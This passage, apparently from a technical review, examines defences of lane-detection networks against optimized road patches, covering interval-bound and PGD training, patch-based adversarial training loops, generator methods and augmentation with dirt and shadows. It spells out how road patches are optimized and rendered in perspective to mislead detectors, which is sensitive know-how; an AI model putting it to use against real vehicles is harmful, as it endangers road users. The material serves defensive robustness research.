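Suppose the true center is at pixel 640 and Δ is 10, so answers from 630 to 650 are acceptable. If the features could push the answer anywhere from 625 to 662, the two ends fall outside the acceptable range by 5 and 12 pixels. The loss is the square of their average, 8.5, or about 72. To lower it, the network has to become both more accurate and less sensitive to its features.

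If the training loss is exactly zero, any image, even an unseen one, whose features lie within κ of a training image's features will get an answer within Δ of that training image's label. Cheng concedes that the loss never approaches zero in practice, so this guarantee never applies to the whole training set. It does apply to any single training image whose own loss is zero, so a partial guarantee is possible.

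The larger gap for patches is that the proof starts from features in the middle of the network, not from pixels, so it doesn't bound how far a given change on the road moves those features. In the reported example κ was 0.01, so the guarantee doesn't cover a stain that moves one feature by 0.02. Starting the intervals at the pixels would close this gap, but the bounds get looser with every layer, which is why Cheng started later.

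His results were mixed. He trained 20 networks from different random starts, took the six best, and trained those for 10 more epochs with the interval loss. Average performance on clean images stayed about the same. He then measured how large a single FGSM step had to be to shift a correct answer by 80 pixels. In two of the networks he discusses, a large share of the images needed a bigger step after the extra training, but another network showed no significant improvement.

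Even the good results are uncertain. The comparison networks apparently didn't get 10 more epochs of ordinary training, so longer training could explain part of the gain. The test also used one-step attacks, and Wong and colleagues' worst networks seemed robust to such attacks until PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. Cheng calls the experiment preliminary and asks for tests on more datasets.

### Would it stop a patch?

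Neither Bond and Lingg nor Cheng tested a road patch. Still, the sizes of the changes allow a rough prediction. A color image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.76 million values. Take a patch that covers 2% of them and changes each by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare it with the largest whole-image changes under the two readings of Bond and Lingg's limit:

| | Whole image, 8/255 | Whole image, 4/255 | Patch on 2% of pixels |
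|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| L2 size | 52 | 26 | 118 |
| Sum of all changes | 86,700 | 43,400 | 27,600 |

The patch changes individual pixels by 16 times the 8/255 limit, and its L2 size is more than twice what that limit allows. Measured on the same scale, its L2 size is also over a thousand times the largest radius that Bond and Lingg's noise test could certify. The patch is therefore well outside the set S, and none of the guarantees about S apply to it.

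The last row, in contrast, is the best argument for expecting some benefit. If the detector's output shifts in proportion to each pixel change, a whole-image attack can move the output by ε times the image's total sensitivity, where a pixel's sensitivity is its influence on the output. A patch can move the output by 0.5 times the sensitivity inside the patch. The patch therefore does more damage only if its area holds more than ε/0.5 of the total sensitivity, which is 6.3% when ε is 8/255. If sensitivity were spread evenly, a patch on 2% of the pixels would do about a third as much damage as the whole-image attack, and a network trained to resist that attack should also resist the patch.

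But a lane detector should be much more sensitive to the road between the lane lines, where the patch lies, than to the sky. If it were more than about three times as sensitive to the patch area as to the image on average, the patch would have a larger effect than the whole-image attack. If the limit was really 4/255, 1.6 times would be enough. The 2% estimate is also probably low once the car gets close, since the patch is wider than the lane. Proportionality is doubtful for changes this large, because it already fails for single steps with much smaller changes.

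Bond and Lingg argue more generally that training on worst cases should push a network toward features that a person would also rely on, and that such features ought to survive many other disturbances. There is little evidence of this for lane detection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on simulated natural disturbances such as shadows and tire marks, PGD training was among the methods that improved accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

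The closest test of the prediction comes from other vision tasks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks with PGD on small whole-image changes and then attacked them with optimized patterns confined to part of the image. In face recognition, the pattern filled a pair of eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. The most robust network, trained at 8/255, identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under strong attacks, and its accuracy without an attack had dropped by about 20 points, to below 70%. On stop signs with optimized stickers, most of the PGD-trained networks did at best slightly better than the original network, and the best one stayed below 50% under stronger attacks. The stop sign test used only 40 signs, so its figures are imprecise, but the training gave limited protection in both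 tasks.

Wu and colleagues considered whether the training had failed to make the networks robust at all or had made them robust to the wrong kind of change. The same networks resisted small whole-image changes much better than eyeglasses and stickers, which supports the second explanation. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) likewise calls whole-image changes an unrealistic model of physical attacks, and extends interval-based training to defend image classifiers against patches.

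Bond and Lingg's networks are therefore unlikely to withstand an optimized road patch, although they might make the attack somewhat harder. Someone could test this with fairly little effort by retraining such a network and optimizing a patch against it.

Raising ε until it allows changes as strong as the patch's won't work. A change of 0.5 is about 128 brightness steps. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training already made no progress at 16, and when they raised the limit gradually to 32, the stop-sign network misclassified more than 90% of clean images. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn the whole image uniform gray, and no network can find lane lines in that. Training against changes as strong as a patch requires limiting the attack to a small part of the image.

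## Adversarial training with optimized road patches

Adversarial training can use road patches instead of small changes to the whole image. The attacker may then alter pixels as strongly as dirt on asphalt would, but only inside a bounded area of road. In the min-max objective, only the set of changes available to the attacker is different. That set is harder to describe than a per-pixel limit because a patch lies flat on the ground, looks different from every distance and must stay darker than lane paint.

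### The training loop

The loop below combines steps from attack studies on lane detectors with patch training for other vision tasks. For one training image, a round goes like this:

1. Choose a rectangle of road ahead of the car, with its distance, sideways position, width and length in metres.
2. Fill it with asphalt gray or random grays, stored as a grid of cells seen from above.
3. Draw the grid into the camera image with the correct perspective.
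4. Compute the detector's loss against the true lane labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to every cell.
5. Shift each cell in the direction that raises the loss, then bring it back within the permitted grays.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of steps, with the patch seen from different positions.
7. Update the network's weights on both the clean image and the patched one.

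The perspective in step 3 comes from the camera's focal length, position and rotation. Blazevic and colleagues read these values from the MetaDrive simulator to convert detected lane points into a view from above, and drawing a patch uses the same geometry in the other direction. For a level camera and a flat road, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at column u and row v:

u = u₀ + f · X/Z

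v = v₀ + f · h/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, h is the height of the camera above the road, and (u₀, v₀) is the image center, which lies on the horizon. With f = 1,000 pixels and h = 1.2 metres, a patch 5.4 metres wide spans 540 pixels at 10 metres and 135 pixels at 40 metres. One metre of its length fills about 11 image rows at 10 metres but less than one row at 40, so fine detail at the far end never reaches the detector. An attack that changed image pixels directly could produce patterns there that no real patch could, and some of the training would use physically impossible attacks.

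A drawn patch needs more than correct perspective to look real. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attack study in the CARLA driving simulator, also shifts the patch's colors to match the lighting and blurs it to match the camera's resolution. These adjustments also help a defender, because if every training patch has crisp edges and the same brightness, the network can learn to recognize pasted rectangles instead of ignoring the pattern. It would then do well in any test that pastes patches the same way, but perhaps badly on a road.

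For the limits in step 5, the Dirty Road rules are a natural choice: only grays, nothing as bright as lane paint, and at most half of the patch altered. The update for each cell is the PGD step with different bounds:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(gradient), darkest gray, lightest gray)

If more than half of the cells now differ from plain asphalt, the loop can reset the least changed ones.

In step 6, moving only the patch leaves the lane lines where they were in the image, so the labels can stay the same. But Sato and colleagues shifted the whole camera view to imitate a drifting car. This moves the lines in the image, though not on the road, so a training loop that does this has to move the labels by the same amount.

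### The objective with a mask

For a view t, the patched image is:

A(x, p, t) = (1 − mₜ) ⊙ x + mₜ ⊙ t(p)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask mₜ is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and t(p) is the patch after perspective, lighting and blur. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses nearly the same formula to attack traffic-sign classifiers. The training objective is then:

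min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ (1 − λ) · L(f(x), y) + λ · max over p in P of the average over t in T of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y) ]

P is the set of patches that meet the color and area limits, and T is the set of views. The weight λ sets how much patched images count relative to clean ones, and λ = 0.5 weights them equally. If the view also shifts the road, x and y shift with it.

The maximum over p is outside the average over views because an attacker prints one pattern, which has to work from every distance. If the order were reversed, the attack could use a different pattern for each view. The loss would be at least as high, but the network would be training against an attack that nobody could carry out on a real road.

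Averaging over all possible views is impossible, so the attack samples a few. *The Outline of Deception* uses four per step, because more views make the attack more robust but increase computation proportionally. A lane-patch loop could also draw one new random view at each step. Ten steps would then cover ten views with no extra computation, although each gradient would be noisier.

The formula only requires a high loss, and a detector can have a high loss because it finds no lines or because it finds a believable line in the wrong place. Training on patches that mostly erase the lines may not teach the network to resist patches that bend them. It seems safer to vary the attack's goal between images, maximizing the loss on one, bending the lines to the left on the next, and bending them to the right on another.

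### How often to make new patches

In the simplest schedule, the defender optimizes a fixed library of patches against the original network, pastes them into training images at random positions and trains as usual. But the weights change during training, while the patches still target the original network's weaknesses. The detector may also memorize the patches instead of becoming robust, because memorizing them is much easier.

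A defender can instead refresh the library after every epoch with a few patches optimized against the current weights. These patches also become outdated, but only by one epoch. The most thorough schedule makes new patches for every batch, so that each image gets one optimized against nearly the same weights that are then trained on it.

Blazevic and colleagues used 500 optimization steps for most of the patches they rendered in the scene. Optimizing one patch for each of Bond and Lingg's 3,082 training images with that many steps would add about 1.54 million gradient computations per epoch (3,082 × 500), compared with 3,082 for ordinary training. Ten steps per image would add 30,820. Sharing one patch among 16 images doesn't reduce these totals, because each step must then process all 16.

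In the table, each library patch gets 500 steps with eight images per step, and every image-specific patch uses one view per step.

| Schedule | Patch gradients per epoch | Over 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fixed patches | none after the start | 200,000 |
| 5 new library patches per epoch | 20,000 | 2 million |
| One patch per image, 10 steps | 30,820 | 3.1 million |
| One patch per image, 500 steps | 1.54 million | 154 million |

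Bond and Lingg's standard training took about 9 hours for 100 epochs, or 5.4 minutes per epoch. If an attack step on one image takes as long as a training step, ten-step patches add 54 minutes to each epoch and 90 hours to the whole run. Patches with 500 steps add 45 hours per epoch and more than six months overall. These estimates may be too high, since Bond and Lingg's own runs with ten extra attack steps were faster than this calculation implies, but a comparable speedup would not make 500-step patches practical on similar hardware.

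The figure of 1.54 million leaves out the drift of the car. Optimizing each patch over one second of driving at 20 frames per second requires processing 20 frames at every step, which raises the total to about 31 million.

Optimizing each patch for ten steps is computationally feasible, but the resulting patches may be weak. If the permitted grays span 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each step must be at least 0.03 for a cell to cross that range, which is too coarse for careful adjustment. The collapse of one-step training on small changes suggests that training on weak patches could also fail. Optimizing full 500-step patches for 50 validation images every few epochs would reveal whether the network resists only weak attacks. This check takes 25,000 gradient computations, fewer than one epoch of training with ten-step patches.

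Another option is to save each image's patch and continue optimizing it in the next epoch. After 50 epochs, each patch has had 500 steps, although the model's weights changed during that time. With 64-by-64 grids, all 3,082 patches contain fewer than 13 million numbers, so they are easy to store. However, the patches may stay close to where they started and miss other weaknesses.

### Incremental Patch Generation

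Incremental Patch Generation builds a varied library with less computation by continuing from earlier patches. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) developed it to make patches meant to hide objects from object detectors. They tested it on YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. They argue that the conventional method, which optimizes each patch over the attacker's whole image collection, keeps producing similar patterns, so a network trained on them remains vulnerable to others.

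IPG optimizes the patch on small random samples of images. It includes each of 23,453 photographs in a sample with a fixed probability, which gives about 550 images. It makes 200 passes over the sample while the step size shrinks, then stores the resulting patch. Next, it draws a new sample, resets the step size and continues from the existing patch. The larger steps let the pattern move away from its previous form, and the new images change the direction in which it moves.

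The conventional method took 49.40 hours to make one patch. IPG made 25 in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each. Lee and colleagues calculate that IPG is 11.1 times as efficient, though the unrounded times give 11.0. The IPG patches were slightly weaker, with an average attack success rate of 0.600 against 0.669. Using samples of 250 images cut the time for 25 patches to 52.25 hours and lowered the success rate only to 0.579. A defender who needs many patches can therefore save half the time with little loss of attack strength.

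The evidence for wider coverage is a plot of the network's internal features, in which IPG patches are more spread out than conventional ones. If the plot uses the patches from the timing test, it compares 25 IPG patches with one conventional patch, and 25 patches would be more spread out than one regardless of how they were generated. Training the detector on IPG patches and measuring its robustness would be a better test.

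For that test, Lee and colleagues drew from a fixed library of 50 IPG patches, pasted them at random positions into training images, and trained on equal shares of clean and patched images. They defined the attack success rate as the share of objects that the detector misses.

| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, clean images | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| Recall, clean images | 0.596 | 0.608 |
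| Objects missed, library patches | 0.621 | 0.162 |
| Objects missed, newly optimized patches | 0.621 | 0.588 |

The network learned to handle the 50 patches but barely improved against new ones. The last row shows a gain of 3 percentage points, which is hard to accept as the significant improvement in robustness that Lee and colleagues describe. The original detector also missed about 40% of objects on clean images, judging by its recall, so a large part of the 0.621 is not due to the patch.

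Even the good result for library patches looks doubtful. The retrained detector's mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, was 0.755 on patched images and 0.468 on clean ones, but covering part of an image shouldn't make its objects easier to find. The patched test images may have come from the training set, in which case the network had memorized scenes as well as patches.

Clean accuracy held up fairly well, but the drop in precision would matter more for a lane detector, because the car may follow a falsely detected line. Road patches lie on the ground in or near the lane, so a library can cover their possible positions much more densely than those of patches in photographs. Dense coverage doesn't protect against a new pattern in a familiar position, though, and IPG's fixed library failed against new patterns.

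### A patch generator inside the loop

Using a separate network to generate patches makes it practical to train on new ones in every batch. *SEGGUARD* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024) used this method for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or vegetation to every pixel. According to the paper, conventional optimization can take more than an hour per patch. At that rate, one epoch over 3,082 images would take more than four months.

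Their generator takes 100 random numbers and, in one version, a target class, and returns a patch in a single pass. It trains for 20 epochs against the original segmentation network, and then the two networks train alternately for 50 epochs. At each iteration, the generator is updated against the segmentation network's latest weights, and the segmentation network trains on the sum of its losses on the clean and patched images. For Bond and Lingg's dataset, the generator would add roughly 3,000 gradient computations per epoch, about a tenth as many as ten-step patches would.

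The loss counts only the 10% of pixels where the network does worst. A lane detector that labels pixels could use the same rule, because most of a road image is easy background that would otherwise dominate the average.

Gittings and colleagues tested three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They measured the mean overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The patches in the table came from conventional optimization, not from the generator. The attacker had the retrained network's weights.

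| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Patched, before | Patched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The contrast with the fixed IPG library is large, though the tasks and scores differ too much for a direct comparison. These figures come from the larger version of the generator with target classes. With a smaller version, which produces coarser patches, DDRNet reached only 0.61 under the same attack. Varying the target class also helped. When patches were designed to insert a particular class into the scene, DDRNet's overlap for that class was 0.16 before training, 0.44 after training with a large generator without target classes, and 0.74 after training with a large generator that had them. This supports varying the attack's goal when training lane detectors against optimized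 patches.

The defense may work less well on roads. Gittings and colleagues pasted their patches flat and at random positions, without perspective, and left the pixels under the patch out of the score. A car's detector most needs to be right about the road under the patch. The attack used to test the defense may also have been weak. It lowered the original ICNet's score to 0.45, while the same type of attack had lowered it to 0.30 in their comparison of attacks. Still, *SEGGUARD* offers the most promising method for lane detectors that label pixels, since they use a similar type of network and the retrained network runs as fast as before.

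### Patches in the MetaDrive simulator

Blazevic and colleagues at Graz University of Technology did the most direct work on lane detectors. Before testing any defense, they measured how vulnerable four networks were. ResNet-50 is a general image network, ERFNet is a fast segmentation network, and SCNN and RESA are specialized lane networks that pass information across the image to bridge gaps in the lines. All four were trained on CULane, a dataset of real photographs, and then used to drive in the MetaDrive simulator at a target speed of 100 kilometres per hour.

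The researchers specified a false map of lane pixels, shifted so that the car would steer right, and optimized the patch until the network's output closely matched this map. In one version, they inserted the patch directly into the camera image, where it stayed in the same position for the rest of the drive. In the other, they optimized a patch for a single frame of a drive without an attack, placed it in the 3D scene and repeated the drive.

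A stopped car counted as a success for the attack. The deviations in the table are averages in metres.

| Network | Success, injected | Deviation, injected | Success, rendered | Deviation, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 0.07 (all stopped) | 98.33% | 0.00 (all stopped) |
| ERFNet | 98.96% | 0.26 | 20.69% | 2.71 |
| RESA | 100.00% | 0.40 | 66.66% | 1.64 |
| SCNN | 100.00% | 0.00 (all stopped) | 47.50% | 0.06 (all stopped) |

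Injected patches almost always worked, but injecting them requires control over the camera's data, and an attacker with that much access would have little need for a patch. Rendered patches are closer to those on a real road, and their success rates ranged from 21 to 98%. Realistic rendering has also weakened patches in object detection. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that draws patches into photographs with realistic geometry and lighting, found that existing attacks failed on most images, although they succeeded nearly every time on simpler benchmarks.

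ERFNet's 21% doesn't necessarily mean it is robust. Blazevic and colleagues suspect that it depends more on where the patch appears in the image. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car moves 0.56 metres per simulation step, so the patch soon looks different from the one frame it was made for. An attack optimized over many frames might do much better, as it did in the Dirty Road study. When the attack on ERFNet worked, it caused the largest average deviation of the four.

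The study counts only those of its 100 scenarios that the car completes without a patch. The 98.33% rate with ResNet-50 must therefore be 59 out of 60, which means the car failed 40 scenarios on a clean road. Blazevic and colleagues attribute such failures to networks trained on CULane misreading lanes in the simulator. ResNet-50's success rate is also higher for rendered patches than for injected ones. They suggest this is because the two versions used different random seeds for the roads, but their list of settings gives the same seed for both. The difference is under 4 points and may just be chance.

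The study proposes using the simulator to generate data for adversarial training, but calls the benefit of such training questionable. It recommends testing Gaussian noise as an alternative.

### Securing the Lane

*Securing the Lane* (2025), the follow-up from Graz, tested both ideas on the same four networks in MetaDrive, comparing Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and adversarial training. It reports that noise and adversarial training significantly reduced attack success without reducing accuracy, while blur was disappointing. This is the only direct claim that patch training works on lane detectors, and it would be an important result if the details held up.

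The university's public record of the paper contains only the abstract, which gives no success rates or accuracy figures from before or after training, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the researchers added noise during training or to the camera images while driving, or whether they optimized new patches after training, and how to interpret the benefit depends on both choices.

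If they added the noise while driving, it was a filter like the ones Sato and colleagues tried in 2020. In those tests, noise strong enough to stop the Dirty Road patch also harmed normal driving. Both results could be right. If the follow-up again optimized each patch for one frame, its patches were probably fragile, and a little noise might break them. Patches optimized over a whole drive would be harder to disrupt. Adding noise during training is augmentation, which the 2020 tests didn't cover, and it could help the network without degrading the images it receives on the road.

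The poor result for blur matches the 2020 tests of median blurring. Blur erases thin lane lines more readily than broad stains.

Whether the test used new patches matters most for adversarial training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the retrained network's measured improvement was 46 points with old patches but 3 points with new ones. If *Securing the Lane* replayed old patches, its reduction in attack success could be large and still be weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

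The accuracy claim is also hard to interpret. The networks in the 2024 study were trained on real photographs and often failed in the simulator even without an attack. If the follow-up started from the same networks and trained them on simulator images, they would also have adapted to the simulator's roads. This could offset a loss of accuracy from training on patches, or even cause part of the gain in robustness. Training a second copy of each network for equally long on clean simulator images would separate the two effects.

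TU Graz seems to be planning tests outside the simulator. Its undated master's thesis offer, *Robust Perception at the Edge*, describes printed patches for a small model car and lightweight defenses that run on the car's onboard computer.

### Other recent work on lane keeping

Several other projects combine lane keeping with adversarial training, but they differ from patch training in the attack or in the part of the system they train. The closest is *A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration* (2026), from Beihang University. It trains a lane detector on adversarial images whose changes follow local gradients, cleans the input block by block, and gives different weights to different lighting and road conditions. On CULane, it reports 27.3% better detection accuracy on average than undefended networks. That figure covers all three measures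 together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial images. "Local" might mean confined to an area, like a patch, but the abstract doesn't mention road patches.

Zhang and colleagues train lane detectors on difficult natural illusions and explicitly exclude adversarial attacks that imitate lanes. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes adversarial training among the defenses it evaluates on OpenPilot's network, but for estimating distances rather than detecting lanes.

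*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested a simulated car with a lane detector followed by a second network that computes the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lanes. Small whole-image changes aimed at the steering network quickly caused failures, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger changes for a similar effect. Adversarial training of the steering network made the driving safer. The thesis didn't test patches, but an attacker can optimize a patch directly against a later network that also receives the camera image, and hardening the lane detector alone won't stop it. A conventional controller that receives only the detected lines doesn't have this weakness.

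## Augmentation with dirt, shadows and occlusions

Augmentation adds random stains, shadows or blocks to the training images, without searching for an optimized patch. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant and consistently helpful approach to natural corruption such as noise and fog. But that finding is about computer vision in general, and natural corruption is not designed to steer a car out of its lane. A lane detector that copes with random dirt may still follow an optimized stain.

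### Dirt, cracks and tire marks

The simplest synthetic dirt is a random mask laid over the image. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a driving dataset with simulated sensor faults, uses one to simulate dirt on the camera lens. Its program divides the image into a 10-by-10 grid, adds random blotches to each cell, and makes them stronger where the image is bright. It randomly scales, rotates and positions three layers of dirt, and adjusts their strength and density to produce light, moderate and heavy versions. The dataset is for testing, but the same method would work in training.

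Lens dirt stays in one place in the image, but dirt on the road grows and slides down the image as the car approaches. A network that has learned to ignore lens dirt may therefore not ignore road dirt. To imitate road dirt, the program has to draw the mask on the ground with the same perspective formulas as for a road patch, which in effect makes this the patch training loop without the attack steps.

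A technique from work on traffic signs can make the dirt look more natural. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) uses a noise process to produce a gray mask of irregular blotches, plus rectangles that represent worn stickers. A generative network trained on just over 200 worn signs then turns the mask into a realistic texture. A road version would need photographs of worn asphalt instead.

For *LanEvil*, their 2024 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues changed the road surface itself in the CARLA simulator. They added single cracks, meshes of cracks, tire marks from emergency braking, and repaired strips, some of which look like lane lines because they are long and straight. They also put guard rails beside the road, since a detector can mistake a rail for a marking. The simulator renders the scene from the moving car, so the perspective and lighting are automatically correct.

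Training on such images should teach a detector that a long streak on asphalt isn't necessarily a lane line. LanEvil doesn't test this, because its 40,000 training images are all free of these disturbances and only the 50,292 test images include them. The earlier *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2020) did train on 88,880 rendered highway images, along with the same number of real ones from CULane. The rendered images varied in lane paint wear, sun position and amount of traffic.

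### Shadows and reflections

A program can fake a shadow by multiplying the brightness inside a random shape by a factor below 1. Suppose sunlit asphalt has a brightness of 0.3, lane paint has 0.8, and the factor is 0.3. In the shadow, the asphalt drops to 0.09 and the paint to 0.24, so the shaded paint is darker than the sunlit asphalt. A network that relies on bright pixels to find lane lines will miss this one. But the paint is still 2.7 times as bright as the asphalt around it, so training on such images pushes the network to use local contrast instead.

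In LanEvil, Zhang and colleagues create shadows by changing the brightness and angle of the simulated light, which casts the outlines of fences, streetlights, wires and railings onto the road. One of the harder cases is sunlight passing through the gaps in a railing, which leaves bright strips that resemble lane lines in both color and shape. Local contrast can't distinguish these strips from real lines, so a detector has to use wider context, such as whether a strip runs along the road. Reflections on wet roads cause similar trouble because white and yellow streetlights match the usual colors of lane paint, and glare can hide the real lines.

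*Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (Lian, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 method that overlays random shadows, bright spots and opaque blocks on lane images. It also says that generic flips and color changes often aren't enough for detecting lane markings in difficult conditions.

### Erasing, pasting and mixing

Cutout fills a random rectangle of the image with a constant color, so the network has to locate the line from the rest of the image and can't rely on any single stretch of paint. Copy-paste inserts an object, such as a car, from one image into another, which should teach a lane detector that lines continue behind traffic. Color augmentation shifts the hue, saturation and brightness of the whole image. It helps with yellow paint, dusk and different cameras, but probably does little against a gray road patch.

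Mixing combines two training images, a and b. *SnapMix* (2020) gives the two standard versions:

MixUp: new image = λ · a + (1 − λ) · b

CutMix: new image = (1 − M) ⊙ a + M ⊙ b

MixUp blends images a and b, giving a a weight λ between 0 and 1. CutMix replaces a rectangle of a, marked by the mask M, with the same rectangle of b. In image classification, both methods also blend the labels. A MixUp image with λ = 0.7 counts as 70% a's class, while CutMix weights each class by its image's share of the area. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) points out that if the pasted rectangle comes from a photo of a dog but shows only background, the area rule still counts it as dog. CutMix is still routinely used, according to *OA-CutMix* (2026).

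Blended labels make less sense for lane positions. If a line crosses some row at column 300 in one image and at column 500 in the other, the average is 400, where neither image has a line. A detector that returns positions should instead train on both sets of lines, with the two losses weighted by λ and 1 − λ. For a detector that labels pixels, each pixel in a CutMix image can keep the label from its source image. These labels are correct, but the lines break off at the edges of the rectangle and continue somewhere else, so the network may learn to accept lines that jump sideways, which seems undesirable when the attack works by bending lines.

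### Which labels to keep

When augmentation hides part of a lane line, the question is whether the label should still include that part. Suppose the camera sees five dashes of a line with 3-metre dashes and 9-metre gaps, a common American highway pattern. The program covers the third dash with a gray block and keeps the full label. The network can still infer the hidden dash's position from the second and fourth dashes, which are visible and 21 metres apart. It already connects dashes across 9-metre gaps, and this example trains it to do so across longer ones.

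If the block covers all five dashes, the line on the other side of the lane and the edge of the road, but the label stays the same, nothing in the image shows where the line is. The network can then lower its loss only by predicting a line where lines usually are, and if this happens often enough, it will predict lines on blank asphalt.

The label should therefore keep a hidden stretch of line only where its position can be inferred from the rest of the image. Elsewhere, the program can delete the stretch from the label, which trains the network to report no line there, or exclude it from the loss, so that the network's output there doesn't affect training.

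*Gen-LaneNet* (2020) draws a similar distinction for a synthetic 3D lane dataset. A detector should recover the parts of a lane hidden by something in the foreground, such as a car, but drop those hidden by the background, such as the crest of a hill. Depth maps and pixel classes determine which case applies to each lane point. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a dataset whose annotations mark visible and occluded lines separately, which would let developers train with either option. In *Automatically Generating High-Precision Simulated Road Networking in Traffic Scenario* (2025), an algorithm fills in hidden lines from the shape of neighboring ones, and the training set includes images without lanes to reduce false detections.

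For imitation road patches, the correct label depends on whether the lane paint stays visible. If the lines are redrawn on top of the patch, as in the Dirty Road study, the full label is correct. If they are not redrawn, opaque random dirt as wide as a Dirty Road patch can hide both lines of a lane, and the program has to trim the labels.

The opposite mistake is to create a visible line that has no label. Lian and colleagues adapted dashcam images to a side-mounted camera and used generative models to paint over the hood of the recording car. One of the two models they tried often added lane markings that didn't exist, even though its instructions listed lane markings as unwanted. Such an image trains the detector to ignore what looks like real paint. Lian and colleagues report better precision, recall and F1 after retraining two detectors on 2,200 adapted images, including in shadow. But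 the adapted images also matched the new camera's viewpoint, so the gain in shadow may come mostly from that match rather than from robustness.

### Attention Area Mixing

Random rectangles mostly land on places that don't confuse the detector. Attention Area Mixing (AAM), which Zhang and colleagues proposed together with LanEvil, looks for places that do and copies them into other images:

1. Run the detector on the dataset and collect the hard examples, meaning images with an accuracy or F1 score below the dataset's average.
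2. For each hard example, compute an attention map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influenced the result.
3. Blur the map slightly, keep the areas above a threshold T, and discard areas smaller than a size S.
4. Compare each remaining area with the labelled lane lines. If the overlap is below a limit θ, the detector was attending to something other than a lane line.
5. Cut out the smallest rectangle around each such area and store it in a collection.
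6. For every image in the dataset, pick a random rectangle from the collection, choose a position for it with the help of the true lines, and blend it in.

The attention map comes from a technique in the Grad-CAM family. Inside the network, each feature map Aᵏ records where in the image one learned feature appears. The usual form of the calculation gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

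wₖ = sum over positions of α · max(0, gradient of the target with respect to Aᵏ)

M = max(0, sum over k of wₖ · Aᵏ)

The target is normally the score of one class, but lane detectors have no such score, so Zhang and colleagues use a lane detection loss. Their formula also sums Aᵏ over all positions, which would give a single number rather than a map, so it is probably a misprint of the formula above.

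Suppose a detector reports a false line along a strip of repaired asphalt. The image scores below average, the map is bright along the strip, and the strip doesn't overlap any labelled line, so AAM cuts it out and blends it into hundreds of other road scenes. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that the labels in those scenes stay the same. If so, training penalizes the detector for following the strip, and it has to learn how the strip differs from paint. *OA-CutMix* describes several other mixing methods that use attention, such as SaliencyMix, but these pick regions that matter for the correct answer rather than regions that mislead the detector.

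The filter for "hard" examples is loose, because an image only has to score slightly below average to count. The description also omits where the hard examples come from. If they come from the training set, they contain none of the benchmark's cracks or special shadows, and the detector has learned from ordinary confusing spots. If any come from the test set, the detector has trained on part of the test data, and the measured gain is too high.

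The 2026 extension, AAM++, adds a second collection, made up of low-attention areas. Zhang and colleagues paste high-attention cutouts where attention should be low and low-attention cutouts where it should be high. They still require areas in the second collection to overlap little with the true lines. As written, this rule selects background the detector was right to ignore. Pasting that background over a lane line is effectively Cutout augmentation with realistic asphalt, which could still help the detector bridge gaps.

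### The LanEvil comparison

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the disturbances reduced accuracy before they tried to lessen the effect. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of their detectors, LaneATT, which is anchor-based, and UFLD, which classifies row by row.

| Disturbance | LaneATT, clean | LaneATT, disturbed | UFLD, clean | UFLD, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 78.66 | 76.23 | 68.47 | 65.90 |
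| Traffic obstruction | 75.84 | 73.18 | 67.58 | 65.64 |
| Shadow | 86.07 | 79.48 | 74.01 | 67.73 |
| Reflection | 78.93 | 71.33 | 70.88 | 64.45 |
| Average | 78.85 | 73.53 | 69.90 | 65.45 |

Road damage, which looks most like a dirty road patch, does relatively little harm on average, but the harm varies widely with severity. Across all five detectors in the study, scores fell by 2.61 points at the mildest of five severity levels and by 19.12 at the most severe. Losses may be larger on real roads than in the simulator. On 1,400 hand-picked real images, a LaneATT network trained on TuSimple lost between 7.48 points (road damage) and 13.55 points (shadow).

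They then retrained LaneATT and UFLD with six methods. AAM raised accuracy by 3.76 points on average. Cutout, copy-paste, color shifts and MixUp mostly raised it by less than 1.5 points each, and PGD training lowered it by 1.45. The disturbances had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by 4.88 points on average, so AAM recovered about three quarters of the loss, assuming it didn't change accuracy on clean images.

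Some of these figures seem inconsistent. The abstract links the 3.76 points to "illumination effects", which would mean shadows and reflections, while the text calls it an average over the illusions. The text also reports an average gain of 1.24 points for the other methods. If this average includes the loss from PGD training, the remaining four must have gained 1.9 points each, which contradicts the statement that they typically stayed below 1.5. The figures agree if the average excludes PGD. The 2026 version reports the same average but counts PGD among the methods with modest improvements and doesn't mention the loss.

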